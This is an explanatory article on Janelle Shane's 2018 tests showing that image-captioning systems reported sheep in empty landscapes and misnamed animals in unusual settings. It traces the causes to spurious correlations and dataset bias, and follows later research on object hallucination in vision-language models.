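# "Do neural nets dream of electric sheep?": Janelle Shane's 2018 tests of image recognition

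## The 2018 post and the captioning systems it tested

On 2 March 2018, Janelle Shane, an optics researcher, showed on her blog AI Weirdness that Microsoft's image captioning service reported sheep in photographs of empty, grassy landscapes. Image captioning software returns a sentence describing a picture, often with a list of keywords. The post, "Do neural nets dream of electric sheep?", also showed that captioning systems mislabeled real sheep and goats as other animals when they were indoors, in cars or in trees.

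Shane works on lasers by day and trains neural networks as a hobby, according to UC San Diego's *When Artificial Intelligence is Funny* (2017). She started her blog as a doctoral student in electrical engineering at the university, according to the author's note in Nautilus' reprint of the post, *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* (2018). The blog is subtitled "the strange side of machine learning". In a typical entry, she feeds a network a long list, such as the titles and plot summaries of more than 100,000 works of Harry Potter fan fiction, and publishes the odd things it generates. For the sheep post, she instead tested systems that other people had built, so she could see their output but not their training data.

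### Two experiments, two systems

The first experiment used the computer vision service of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, which returns text for each picture a developer submits. Shane included the results for three landscapes in her post. Azure's output for the first mentioned sheep, but she zoomed all the way in and found none. Azure also tagged the second picture "sheep". Shane knew there were sheep nearby, but none were in the frame. The same picture was tagged "rainbow", probably, she thought, because the scene was wet and rainy. Azure reported nonexistent sheep in the third picture as well. Shane said the service had reported sheep every time she gave it a landscape of this type, but she didn't say how many she had tried.

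For the second experiment, Shane asked Twitter users for pictures of sheep in unusual places and posted the resulting captions. She mentions only near the end of the post that she "mostly used" another program for this thread, NeuralTalk2, which is free captioning software from Stanford University. The two halves of the post therefore rest largely on different systems, and Shane does not say which one produced each of the animal mix-ups she lists.

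Shane wrote of neural networks in general, "They only see sheep where they expect to see them," but her evidence came from two programs. The claim may well be true of both, though the post does not show a single model reporting sheep on a bare hillside and also missing a sheep in a kitchen.

### How a network learns the word "sheep"

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations containing millions of adjustable numbers, known as weights. To train it to match words to pictures, engineers collect photographs that people have already labeled or described. For each photograph, the network gives every word in its vocabulary a score, *p*, between 0 and 1. A training program then calculates a penalty by comparing the scores with what people wrote. In the usual version, a word that appears in the human text adds −ln(*p*) to the penalty, and a word that does not appear adds −ln(1 − *p*).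 If the human caption mentions sheep, the word "sheep" adds about 2.3 when its score is 0.1 and about 0.1 when its score is 0.9. The program adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty, then repeats the process with more pictures.

The penalty depends only on the score and the human text, not on which part of the photograph produced the score. If nearly every green slope in the training pictures has sheep on it, a network that responds to green slopes will do almost as well as one that responds to woolly animals, and training does little to correct it. The link between grass and the word "sheep" is a spurious correlation, one that holds in the training data but is not what the label means. Shane explained her result this way, suggesting that the network had taken "sheep" to mean "a sort of treeless grassiness".

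A spurious correlation does no visible harm until a system meets different pictures. Dataset bias is a systematic difference between the pictures a system learns from and those it will meet later. The most relevant dataset here is Microsoft's Common Objects in Context (COCO), which many captioning researchers used in those years. Its training portion held 82,783 photographs with five human-written captions each. COCO shows objects in their usual surroundings, so an empty hillside is a poor candidate for inclusion, and a person captioning one would be unlikely to mention the absence of sheep.

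The trained system attaches tags to a picture, each a single word, such as "sheep", with a confidence score. *Does anyone have a picture of sheep in a really unusual place?* (Lexica, 2018), a MetaFilter discussion of the post, includes an example from that week. On 3 March a reader sent Azure a painting of Jesus holding a lamb. Azure returned the tags "person", with a confidence of 0.98, and "cellphone", with 0.87. It captioned the painting "a man talking on a cell phone", with a confidence of 0.47. A high confidence score evidently meant only that the picture resembled training pictures that people had labelled with the word, not that the object was there.

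### Microsoft's captioning pipeline

Microsoft's researchers had published a detailed account of how they generated captions. *From Captions to Visual Concepts and Back* (Fang, Deng and colleagues, 2014) introduced the basic design, which finds likely words, builds sentences from them, then chooses the sentence that best fits the picture.

The first stage is a set of word detectors, one for each of the 1,000 commonest words in the COCO captions. These include verbs and adjectives as well as nouns. Older detectors usually learned from photographs on which people had drawn a box around each object. Fang and colleagues had no boxes, only captions. A caption with "sheep" in it told the training program that something in the photograph deserved the word, but not where. Their method, multiple instance learning, treats a photograph as a bag of overlapping regions. The detector scores each region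 separately and combines the results:

*P*(word) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

Here *p*₁ is the score of the first region, *p*₂ that of the second, and so on. One high-scoring region is enough to push the total close to 1, and so are many low-scoring ones. The system scanned a grid of 12 by 12 regions, and if all 144 scored 0.01 for some word, the whole photograph would score about 0.76. Each region spanned roughly two-fifths of the photograph's longer side, so a region with an animal in it usually included a good deal of the surroundings.

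Words that pass a threshold go to a language model, a program that estimates how likely each word is to come next. This one was trained on the more than 400,000 COCO captions. It builds sentences from left to right, extending the most promising fragments at each step and dropping the rest, and it favors detected words that it has not yet used. Fang and colleagues saw an advantage in the word patterns it learned from the captions. For instance, "running" follows "horse" more often than "talking" does, which can help rule out false detections. The same patterns can cause errors when a photograph is unusual, because the model may choose a probable wrong word over a correct but improbable one.

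The last stage ranks the finished sentences. Two further networks turn the picture and each candidate sentence into vectors (lists of numbers), and the system measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction. The ranking model was trained to score a photograph's true caption above 50 captions drawn at random from other photographs. This is a fairly coarse test because a random caption will usually describe a quite different scene, so the model would seldom have had to tell a field with sheep from a field without them.

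Tran, He and colleagues (2016), in *Rich Image Captioning in the Wild*, adapted this research system for public use. They replaced the word detectors with a newer, deeper network, which averages its features over the whole photograph before scoring the words. They also added recognition of celebrities and landmarks, and a confidence model that predicts a caption's quality from the picture, the sentence and the earlier scores. They trained the confidence model on about 2,500 captions that people had rated excellent, good, bad or embarrassing. In the published tests, whenever the confidence fell below 0.25, the system replaced its sentence with a stock phrase of the form "this image is about" followed by the top-scoring concept.

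The fallback catches some errors but misses many. On a test set of Instagram pictures, the average confidence was 0.59 for captions that people rated excellent, 0.26 for bad ones, and 0.20 for embarrassing ones. The average for bad captions was just above the cutoff. The fallback phrase also repeats the tag, even when the tag is wrong.

This system learned mostly from COCO. One word detector learned 700 concepts from COCO pictures, and a second learned about 1,500 objects from pictures that the team had gathered from commercial image search engines. The language model, which wrote the sentences, and the ranking model, which chose among them, were trained on COCO alone, even though some words could come from the wider set of pictures.

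Tran and colleagues tested the system on pictures from several sources. Without the fallback, people rated 73.4% of the captions excellent or good on COCO photographs that the system had not trained on, 44.9% on a set of photographs from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and 31.5% on Instagram pictures. The fallback raised these figures to 75.2%, 55.7% and 47.9%. Some of the Instagram pictures were filtered or abstract and would have been hard for any system of the time, but the drop of nearly 30 points between COCO and the MIT photographs without the fallback is a measure of dataset bias. The system's builders published these results two years before Shane's post.

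### Did Azure run this pipeline in March 2018?

The system that Tran and colleagues described probably produced the captions in Shane's tests, though the last step in that link is an inference. Tran and colleagues wrote that they had released their system in Microsoft Cognitive Services, a collection of ready-made AI tools for developers. According to Microsoft's page for the research project, the work led to the captioning service in that collection and to CaptionBot, a public demonstration. The collection also includes the Computer Vision API, which returns tags and captions. Hernandez (2017), in *Microsoft Cognitive Services Finds Faces, Recognizes Landmarks*, dates Microsoft's blog post announcing the API's general release to April 2017, less than a year before Shane's tests.

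The best evidence that nothing fundamental changed in between is from 2020, when Microsoft brought out a new captioning model and compared it with the one its products and services had used "since 2015". *Apps can now narrate what they see in the world* (boxinli, 2020), a post for developers, shows captions from the two models side by side. For one picture, the new model gave "A person using a microscope", while the old one had given "A person sitting at a table using a laptop". This sort of error is to be expected from a system trained on many pictures of laptops and few of microscopes.

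Smaller details also fit. The reseller Grey Matter's *Microsoft Cognitive Services*, an undated product page, gives the number of tags as more than 2,000, close to the 700 and 1,500 of the two published detectors. In the MetaFilter example, the keywords accompanying the caption included "talking", "eating" and "old", words that a detector learns from captions rather than from a list of objects.

However, none of these documents identifies the exact model Azure used in March 2018. Microsoft could have retrained parts of it on other pictures after 2016 without changing the design. The published pipeline is a good guide to how Azure produced its captions, but it doesn't show which training photographs led the service to report sheep.

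### NeuralTalk2

NeuralTalk2, the program behind most of the Twitter thread, has a simpler design. It grew out of Stanford research published in *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions* (Karpathy and Li, 2015). Colfax Research's *Machine Learning on 2nd Generation Intel® Xeon Phi™ Processors* describes it as two networks joined end to end. The first, of a type common in image recognition, condenses the picture into a list of numbers that represent its visual features. The second, a recurrent network, uses those features to write the sentence one word at a time. It produces a probability for every word that could come first. Once the first word is chosen, it does the same for the second, taking account of the word already written, and continues until the most likely next item is the end of the sentence.

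Azure's published design has a list of detected words that an engineer can inspect, and a ranking stage that compares whole sentences with the picture. NeuralTalk2 has neither. It always writes a full sentence, with no stock phrase to use when its confidence is low. Each word depends on the picture and the words before it, so an early mistake can affect the rest of the sentence. Once the program has written "a dog", the words that follow will tend to be about dogs.

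The two systems probably shared training data. The pretrained version of NeuralTalk2 that its developers offered for download had also been trained on COCO. Shane did not say which version she ran, but anyone who wanted captions without days of training would have used that one. If she did, both systems relied heavily on the same collection of captioned photographs, and similar tendencies in their captions would be less of a coincidence, even though the programs were so different.

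## Sheep reported in empty fields

Shane's three landscapes were green, open and treeless. On AI Weirdness, she gave the same explanation for the false "rainbow" tag as for the sheep. The network had probably linked each word with the scenery that usually goes with it, and had not learned that a rainbow needs a band of colors.

The rainbow supports Shane's case because few things in a landscape look like one, whereas Azure could have simply mistaken pale rocks on a hillside for distant sheep. Later in the post, Shane gives a slightly different account, saying that networks report sheep when they find "patches of furlike texture" together with a lot of green. Rough grass might supply that texture. She did not alter the pictures to test whether a green background was enough without it.

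### Shortcuts

Researchers call a rule like "grass means sheep" a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), a review that cites the sheep result, defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail in harder conditions, such as those of the real world.

Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated the idea by training a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When they broke the link between shape and position, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned the positions of the shapes rather than their appearance.

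At least three rules fit the training pictures, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People would go by shape, but nothing in the pictures favors that rule over the others. The network could use the shortcut based on position because it had separate weights for every position in the picture. A convolutional network, which applies the same weights everywhere, could not have done this. Captioning systems use convolutional networks, but they can still learn a shortcut based on grass, which looks much the same wherever it is.

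Ordinary testing does not expose shortcuts. Engineers usually split one collection at random into training and test pictures, so any link between grass and sheep appears in both. To find a shortcut, they need to test on pictures that differ systematically from the training pictures, called out-of-distribution pictures.

A program can score well by detecting hillsides instead of sheep. Suppose that 500 photographs in a collection of 10,000 show green hillsides, and 450 of these have sheep in them. Another 50 photographs show sheep elsewhere. A program that reports sheep whenever it detects a hillside will be wrong about all 50 empty hillsides and all 50 photographs of sheep elsewhere, but it will still be right 99% of the time.

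A real network gives scores, and training lowers a penalty instead of counting mistakes. If a network could detect hillsides but not sheep, the penalty would be lowest when it gave "sheep" a score of 0.9 on every hillside and about 0.005 everywhere else. The average penalty per photograph would be 0.047, compared with 0.199 for a network that gave every photograph a score of 0.05, so detecting hillsides removes about three-quarters of the penalty. The remaining quarter is an incentive to learn what sheep look like. The star-and-moon network had no such incentive because its shortcut fitted the training pictures perfectly. Until a network learns what sheep look like, it will give an empty hillside the same 0.9 as one covered in sheep.

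Collecting ten times as many photographs in the same proportions would not change these scores. Geirhos and colleagues write that even very large datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

### How grass can add up to a sheep

The design of the word detector can make the problem worse, because the formula used by Fang and colleagues lets many low-scoring regions add up. Suppose each of the 144 regions of an empty hillside scores 2% for "sheep". The score for the whole photograph is then

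1 − 0.98¹⁴⁴ ≈ 0.95

A photograph in which one region scores 95% and the others score zero would get the same total.

The formula treats the regions as independent evidence, but adjacent regions shared six-sevenths of their width, so the detector was largely counting the same grass repeatedly. Training would have lowered the regional scores for grass if COCO had contained enough empty hillsides, but it probably had few. The next step would not have caught the error either. Fang and colleagues set the cutoff for each word by checking how often its detections were correct on photographs held back from training. Grass and sheep presumably appeared together just as often in those photographs.

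Azure probably wasn't using this formula by 2018. The 2016 system of Tran and colleagues averaged the visual features over the whole picture before scoring words. With averaging, 144 weak signals no longer add up to a strong one, but each part of the picture counts in proportion to its area. If grass fills 80% of a picture and a sheep fills 2%, the grass has 40 times the sheep's weight. The sheep can still determine the result if the network responds much more strongly to wool than to grass. But if the network has learned to count grass as evidence of sheep, a picture of almost nothing but grass will score highly for "sheep".

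### The detector or the language model?

Both calculations put the fault in the visual part of the system, but the part that writes the sentences could also have introduced sheep. Fang and colleagues' language model could add any word that had followed the previous one somewhere in the training captions, even if no detector had found it. For example, "sheep" would be a likely choice after "a herd of". This can't fully explain Shane's results, because Azure also tagged her second landscape "sheep", and the published design detects words before it writes any sentence.

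Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues tried to separate the two causes in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). Object hallucination means naming an object that is not in the picture. They checked the systems' captions of COCO photographs for 80 kinds of object. They counted an object as present if annotators had outlined it or any human caption mentioned it. The systems named at least one absent object in 7.4% to 17.7% of their captions for ordinary COCO test photographs. The figure was 15.4% for a simple model that, like NeuralTalk2, condenses the whole picture into one list of numbers.

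Furniture accounted for 20% to 50% of the hallucinated objects. Errors involving animals became common when the test photographs combined objects that had not appeared together in training.

To investigate the causes, Rohrbach and colleagues trained two further models. One predicted objects from the picture alone, and the other predicted the next word from the preceding words alone. They then checked which would make the same mistake as the captioning system. One system wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for a picture with no fork. The picture-only model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the text-only model ranked "fork" first, so the error evidently came from word patterns the system had learned.

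They also removed parts of one captioning model step by step. The full version hallucinated objects in 10.8% of captions. The rate rose to 14.2% when the model averaged the visual features instead of focusing on selected regions, and to 25.7% without information about where features were in the picture. The versions that hallucinated most tended to make the same mistakes as the text-only model, while those that hallucinated least tended to make the same mistakes as the picture-only model. Systems seem to rely on language habits when they get little from the picture. The rise to 14.2% is relevant to Azure because its published detector also averaged its features, though the rest of its design was different.

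Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2021), in *Let there be a clock on the beach*, tested the influence of the training data by changing it. They swapped objects in the training captions so that the usual pairs appeared together less often. For example, "a person is playing with a dog" became "a fork is playing with a dog". They also gave the captioning models a list of the objects in each picture and altered that list to match the new captions.

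One model hallucinated objects in 10.1% of captions. The list alone reduced this to 6.4%, and adding the most effective way of swapping objects reduced it to 5.9%. In a second model, the rate fell from 9.1% to 7.1% with the list and to 6.2% with swapping as well. Breaking up familiar pairs by swapping objects helped, but in both models the better information about the picture from the list helped more. Biten and colleagues put the lowest rate their method could reach at 2% to 3% and attributed most of the remaining errors to the visual features.

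### Erasing objects from photographs

Shane found existing pictures of empty fields. *ROME* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) made similar pictures by erasing objects from 226 COCO photographs and using software to fill the gaps with plausible background. Erasing different combinations of objects produced 9,250 pairs of pictures, each with a fuller and an emptier version of a scene, which were used to test Azure and four other captioning systems. Paid raters gave the edited pictures 3.33 for naturalness on a scale of 1 to 4, close to the 3.56 they gave untouched photographs.

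Each system captioned both pictures in a pair. A program flagged the pair if the caption for the edited picture named a kind of object that the original's caption did not, or a kind that the researchers had erased completely, such as the only vase. Two of the researchers then checked the flagged pairs by hand.

The program flagged 1,895 pairs for Azure, and the researchers confirmed an error in 1,670 of them, so the flags had a precision of 88%. The results don't show how often Azure's captions were wrong, because the researchers did not check the pairs that the program passed, and one picture could belong to many pairs.

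Across all five systems, 41% of the confirmed errors involved calling one object by another's name, 34% leaving objects out, 23% miscounting and 2% misdescribing an action. Some of the false alarms came from the checking software, which in one case misread the plural "sheep" as singular.

Microsoft released a new captioning model in 2020, so Yu and colleagues almost certainly tested a later system than Shane did. Their results show that Azure still made mistakes on natural-looking scenes, but they don't show how often it reported something that had been erased.

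### Absent objects in current models

Vision-language models take images and text and answer in text, so researchers can ask them whether an object is in a picture. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) took questions from an existing test and replaced the objects in them with objects that the scene made easy to misjudge. For a photograph of a cow in a rural scene, they replaced "Is there a truck in the image?" with a question about a sheep. Half of the 50 new questions were about absent objects that suited the scene, and half were about objects that were present but out of place. Four models scored between 96 and 100 on the original questions but between 58 and 61 on the new ones, where guessing would give about 50.

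A larger test included 1,000 questions about absent but plausible objects. GPT-5 wrongly answered yes to 11% of them, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, to 15%.

Asking about an object differs from Shane's test, however, because the question itself can suggest a sheep. In an extreme case from *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), Mickus, Savelli and colleagues asked MiniCPM-V 4.5, another small open model, what the black sheep in a photograph was doing. It replied that the sheep was grazing on the surrounding green lawn with its head lowered. All three annotators marked the black sheep as invented.

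A better way to isolate the effect of the background is to ask the same question about pictures with and without an object's usual surroundings. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) did this with pictures that did not contain the object. It used GPT-4 to suggest things that often appear with the object, then an object detector to find the pictures where these were most and least evident. On COCO pictures, Qwen3.5, a model from 2026, falsely reported objects 6.8% of the time when the associated thing was present and 0.3% when it was absent. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 11.2% and 1.4%. These results include only the associated thing with the largest effect for each object, so a typical background would probably matter less.

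In one experiment on the source of the errors, they removed the pieces of the picture that contained the object before the model processed it. Qwen2-VL, an older model, still reported the object in 35% of COCO pictures with the object's usual surroundings and 15% of those without. The missing pieces made these pictures unlike the training data, which may have raised both rates. The model also reported objects in 5.5% of completely black pictures, which had no background that could cause the error.

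In another experiment, they trained simple classifiers on the output of Qwen2-VL's vision encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers. These classifiers also recognized objects less reliably when the usual surroundings were missing, by about as much as the full model did. This shows that the vision encoder can depend on background even without the language part, though the experiment tested only missed objects, not invented ones.

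Other work points to language as a possible cause. *Mirage Probes* (2026) cites a finding by Tong and colleagues that vision-language models give confident and often correct answers about pictures they haven't been shown. Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Blind but Silenced*, argue that models often retain the right visual information but that language habits override it. When they adjusted LLaVA-NeXT to give the picture more weight, the share of its captions with a hallucinated object fell from 40.7% to 35.4%. Most of the errors remained, so either the override explains only some of them or the adjustment only partly corrects it.

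The newest measurements, from October 2026, are in *MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which erased one essential part from the object in a photograph, such as the handlebar of a bicycle, and asked nine models released that year whether the part was visible. The misleading cue was the rest of the object rather than a landscape. The models answered correctly for 94% to 100% of the original photographs but only 40% to 70% of the edited ones. On the edited photographs, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 47%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 54% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 70%. People answering the same question were right 98% of the time.

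Luo and colleagues then told the models that an object detector had failed to find the part. All nine improved. The report worked best when it came after a model's first answer, but even then between 44% and 85% of the model's original errors remained. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a simple classifier using the model's internal state could tell edited photographs from originals better than the model's own answers did. The model may therefore have had information about the missing part that it did not use, although the classifier could also have been detecting traces of the editing.

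## Sheep, goats and giraffes in unexpected settings

The pictures that Twitter users sent Shane did contain animals, but the captions misidentified them. She reported on AI Weirdness that sheep indoors were labeled as cats, and sheep on leashes or in someone's arms as dogs. Sheep in cars were labeled as dogs or cats, and sheep in water could be labeled as birds or even polar bears. Sheep painted orange were labeled as flowers, and goats in trees as birds or possibly giraffes.

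Most of the wrong names belong to animals that people often photograph in the same setting. The orange sheep fit this pattern less well, because their color had changed rather than their surroundings. A MetaFilter commenter noticed the opposite error in a caption that called a pink sheep a "brown and white animal", replacing its real color with an ordinary animal color.

### Fur in a kitchen

Shane thought that just as fur and green suggest a sheep to a network, fur and kitchen shapes suggest a cat. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence, shows how the setting can outweigh a correct clue. If appearance and setting are independent clues, then

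odds of sheep against cat = *a* × (*s* / *c*)

Here *a* is how many times more likely the animal's appearance is for a sheep than for a cat, and *s* and *c* are the numbers of training photographs with sheep and cats in that setting. Suppose a collection has 600 photographs of cats in kitchens and two of sheep in kitchens, and a patch of wool is 50 times more likely on a sheep than on a cat. The odds of a sheep are 50 × 2/600, or one to six, so "cat" is the better guess. On a hillside, with 300 photographs of sheep and six of cats, the odds for the same patch of wool are 50 × 300/6, or 2,500 to one in favor of "sheep".

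Training pushes a network's scores toward the odds this formula gives, though the network does not calculate it explicitly. The remedy is for the network to get more information from the animal itself. If its hooves, ears and face multiplied the odds of sheep over cat by 1,000, "sheep" would win even in the kitchen, by about three to one.

Li and colleagues describe a similar cause of errors in current models, which answer based on the surroundings when the part of the picture showing the object gives only weak evidence. In one example, GPT-5 recognized a computer mouse in an office but missed a prominent train in the same picture.

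Azure's caption for the painting of Jesus holding a lamb, "a man talking on a cell phone", is a more extreme case because it left the lamb out instead of calling it another animal. None of the 16 tags listed with the caption was an animal either. Yet the caption's confidence was 0.47, close to the average of 0.51 for captions that people rated good for Instagram pictures in the 2016 tests by Tran and colleagues. The lamb was not the only unusual thing about the picture, though, since the picture was also a painting.

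### Pictures chosen for their oddity

Shane's examples show that these errors happened but not how often. She asked for pictures of sheep in unusual places, chose which captions to publish and did not count the correct ones. She also did not test the same animals in ordinary places, where captioning systems made many mistakes too. People rated 26.6% of the captions from Tran and colleagues' basic system as bad or embarrassing even on COCO photographs, the kind it had trained on.

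The same ratings give a better idea of what happens on unfamiliar pictures, because nobody chose these pictures for their oddity. Without the fallback phrase, the share of captions rated excellent or good was 42 percentage points lower on Instagram pictures than on COCO photographs. The older system of Fang and colleagues scored lower on both sets (67.4% on COCO and 25.4% on Instagram) but had the same gap. Instagram pictures differ from COCO's in many ways, so the gap can't be attributed to unusual settings alone.

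### The same animals in new places

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), published four months after Shane's post, isolated the effect of location much better. It opens with a similar example. Clarifai, a commercial recognition service, labeled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. For another beach picture, they included "mammal" but not "cow".

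For their main experiment, Beery and colleagues used 57,868 pictures from camera traps at 20 locations in the American Southwest, covering 15 kinds of animal. Camera traps are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement, so the background at each one hardly changes and no photographer chooses what to include. The researchers trained a network on pictures from ten locations, then tested it on pictures taken there on other days and on pictures from nine new locations.

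With empty frames removed, the network named the wrong animal in 19.06% of pictures from familiar locations and 41.04% of those from new ones. The mix of species was similar in both, and the new locations were ordinary spots in the same region.

Beery and colleagues then cropped each picture to a box around the animal, and the error rates fell to 8.14% at familiar locations and 19.56% at new ones. This fits the idea that the background had misled the network, although cropping also made the animals larger in the picture. But the error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations, so the scenery outside the box can't have been the whole problem. The network may also have relied on lighting, camera angle or the background left inside the box.

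More pictures from the same locations helped very little. Using all the training pictures from each location instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy at new locations from 80.6% to 83.4%. By another estimate, the network needed 10,000 examples of an animal to do as well at new locations as it did with 500 at familiar ones.

Some of the errors look like milder versions of those Shane found. The network labeled one bobcat "cat" in three pictures in a row, and it labeled another bobcat, in an unfamiliar pose, "raccoon" with a confidence of 0.84.

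Finding an animal was easier than naming it. A detector that only had to draw a box around each animal scored about 77 out of 100 at familiar locations and 71 at new ones. In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) built a remedy on this approach, in which a general detector finds the animal and a classifier trained on a small set of local pictures then names it. *WildIng* (2026) combined the 2018 pictures with pictures from the Serengeti to test recognition across regions.

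### Objects pasted into photographs

Yu, Yao and colleagues added objects to photographs in *Automated Testing of Image Captioning Systems* (2022), a year before the ROME study erased objects from them. Their software, MetaIC, cut objects out of Flickr photographs and pasted them into randomly chosen COCO photographs. The caption for the edited photograph was supposed to name everything in the original caption plus the added object, with each noun correctly singular or plural.

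The researchers tested Azure on 4,000 pairs of original and altered pictures. MetaIC flagged 3,548 pairs, and two of the researchers confirmed an error in 3,429, or about 86% of all pairs. The pasted objects caused most of the errors. Across Azure and five other systems, only 120 of 16,825 confirmed cases came from a mistake in the original picture's caption.

However, the 86% includes captions that left out the new object or used a wrong plural, not just those that misnamed an animal. A person writing one sentence about a busy picture might leave something out too. The test also didn't compare likely combinations with unlikely ones, so it can't separate the effect of a surprising object from the effect of clumsy pasting.

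A neighboring animal can affect a caption in the same way a kitchen can. One system described a sheep beside a zebra as "a couple of zebra". Another correctly captioned a black bear, but when the researchers added a black horse, it reported a second bear. When the horse overlapped the bear more, it labeled both as black sheep. Yu and colleagues also cite a photograph of Barack Obama and his wife that a system had captioned "a man in suit and tie talking on a cell phone", which is very close to Azure's caption for Jesus and the lamb.

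### Were there too many giraffes?

Shane wrote that Azure was "somewhat notorious for seeing giraffes everywhere" and put this down to a "rumored overabundance" of giraffes in the original dataset. She gave no source or count. Two MetaFilter readers asked about the giraffes, but nobody answered them.

The mechanism is plausible. In the formula above, tripling the number of training photographs of giraffes among trees would triple the odds of "giraffe" for any long-legged, tan animal among branches. If the dataset was COCO, giraffes are almost certainly more common in it than in the photographs most people take, because they are one of only ten kinds of animal in its 80 object categories. That could be enough to cause mistaken identifications of giraffes, whether or not COCO has more giraffes than sheep.

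Counting the giraffes in COCO would therefore not show whether they caused the false reports. A proper test would train the same system on fewer giraffes and check whether it reported nonexistent ones less often. Nobody has published a figure for how often Azure did this. The goats in trees are weak evidence, since Shane mentions giraffes only as a possible label for them.

### Visual Chatbot and the spotless giraffe

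In June 2018, Shane wrote on AI Weirdness about Visual Chatbot, an academic demonstration program that answered questions about pictures. It did not report nonexistent sheep as other systems had, but it had similar trouble with goats in trees. It did invent other animals, and described a stick lying on dirt as a bird standing on a rock in the snow. Shane suspected that it had rarely been trained on pictures without a person or animal.

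The program could answer questions, so Shane asked it to explain its mistakes, but its explanations were useless. Its answers to further questions implied that dogs have horns and that birds do not fly. It answered no to "do bunnies fly?" and yes to "can bunnies fly?". When it could not name a color, it replied that the photo was black and white, even if it wasn't, presumably because people had given that answer about real black-and-white photos in its training data. The program had learned what explanations sound like, so its answers did not show how it had produced a caption.

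Shane returned to giraffes five years later, after one was born without spots at Brights Zoo in Tennessee on 31 July 2023. It was probably the first spotless giraffe born since 1972. She showed its picture to two recent models, MMICL and InstructBLIP, and reported the results on AI Weirdness. MMICL's descriptions kept repeating that a giraffe was standing next to a fence. InstructBLIP's descriptions added two chairs, a person in a grey shirt and a pink umbrella.

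When Shane asked whether the giraffe's coat was unusual, InstructBLIP once answered that it was brown and that brown was a rare color. On other tries it described the coat as spotted or striped, or answered that the giraffe was wearing a coat. When she asked whether the animal was "striped, spotted, or plain", the answer was striped, but it changed to spotted when she listed "spotted" first.

Shane suggested three reasons for the failures. First, models do best on pictures that were in their training data, and this giraffe picture was new to the internet. Second, they are trained to give the most likely answer, which tends to "sand away the unusual". Third, developers publish their models' best work, whereas she was "zeroing in on their worst work", partly because it was entertaining. The third reason applies equally to her 2018 tests with sheep.

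This time she also showed InstructBLIP a baby giraffe with a normal coat as a control, and got the same range of answers, including "striped". That weakens the first two reasons, at least for the questions about the coat. A model that was falling back on the typical giraffe should have called the normal one spotted every time. InstructBLIP seems to have used very little information about either animal's coat, and its one good answer was probably luck.

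### Altered animals and current models

Later researchers ran larger versions of this kind of test. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to give 91 animals an extra leg, producing 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They asked five leading models how many legs each animal had. The models were right every time on a sample of unaltered pictures, but only 2.12% of the time on the altered ones.

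The full benchmark also included altered logos, flags, chessboards and other familiar images. Average accuracy was 17.05%, and about three-quarters of the answers were the ones expected for the unaltered images. Removing the background raised accuracy to 38.14%, so the surroundings contributed to the errors, as they had in Shane's pictures. The rest of the animal probably acts as a setting too, since a model that has recognized a puma can answer "four" without counting its legs.

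The output of the models' vision encoders often contained the information about the extra leg. Simple classifiers that Vo and colleagues trained on this output were correct about the leg counts 95.26% of the time.

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on newer models, using 554 pairs of normal and altered pictures. The average accuracy of 16 models fell from 91.6% on the normal pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 dropped from 96.9% to 47.5%, while the best open model, Gemma-4-31B, reached 64.6% on the altered pictures. In more than three-quarters of the errors on the altered pictures, the models gave the usual number.

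The models still gave the usual number for 64% to 67% of pictures when the researchers had removed something, such as a leg, compared with 22% to 36% when the researchers had added something. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models must have recognized the subject from the picture. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points. The models had to answer without reasoning first in most of these tests, but letting four models reason raised their accuracy by only 3.8 points.

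Training on unusual examples helps mostly with similar subjects. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) trained two small Qwen models on simple computer-drawn birds and normally four-legged animals, varying the number of legs. The models' accuracy on Vo and colleagues' altered animals rose from zero to between 22% and 35%. Gains on the other subjects were smaller and less consistent.

These experiments changed the animal rather than its location. *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) came closer to Shane's sheep in kitchens, using generated pictures such as a small wooden boat in a bathroom. Models answered six questions about each picture, and their score depended on their weakest answer. GPT-4.1, which had also written the questions, did best of eight older models, with 60% on unusual pictures and 86% on ordinary ones. People scored 96% on the unusual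 pictures. Objects in the wrong setting were among the easier cases, and most models did worse on objects with odd colors or in odd states, such as burning ice.

Li and colleagues' larger test used real photographs, and the right answer to half of its questions was yes. GPT-5 answered yes to only 42%, so it missed more objects than it falsely reported.

The newest results, from November 2026, show a large improvement on altered images. In *BaseRSI*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested models on 128 questions from Vo and colleagues' benchmark. GPT-6 Luna scored 50.8%, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 62.8%, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, scored 74.7%. The 2025 models averaged 17.05% on the full benchmark, though it may differ in difficulty from the smaller set.

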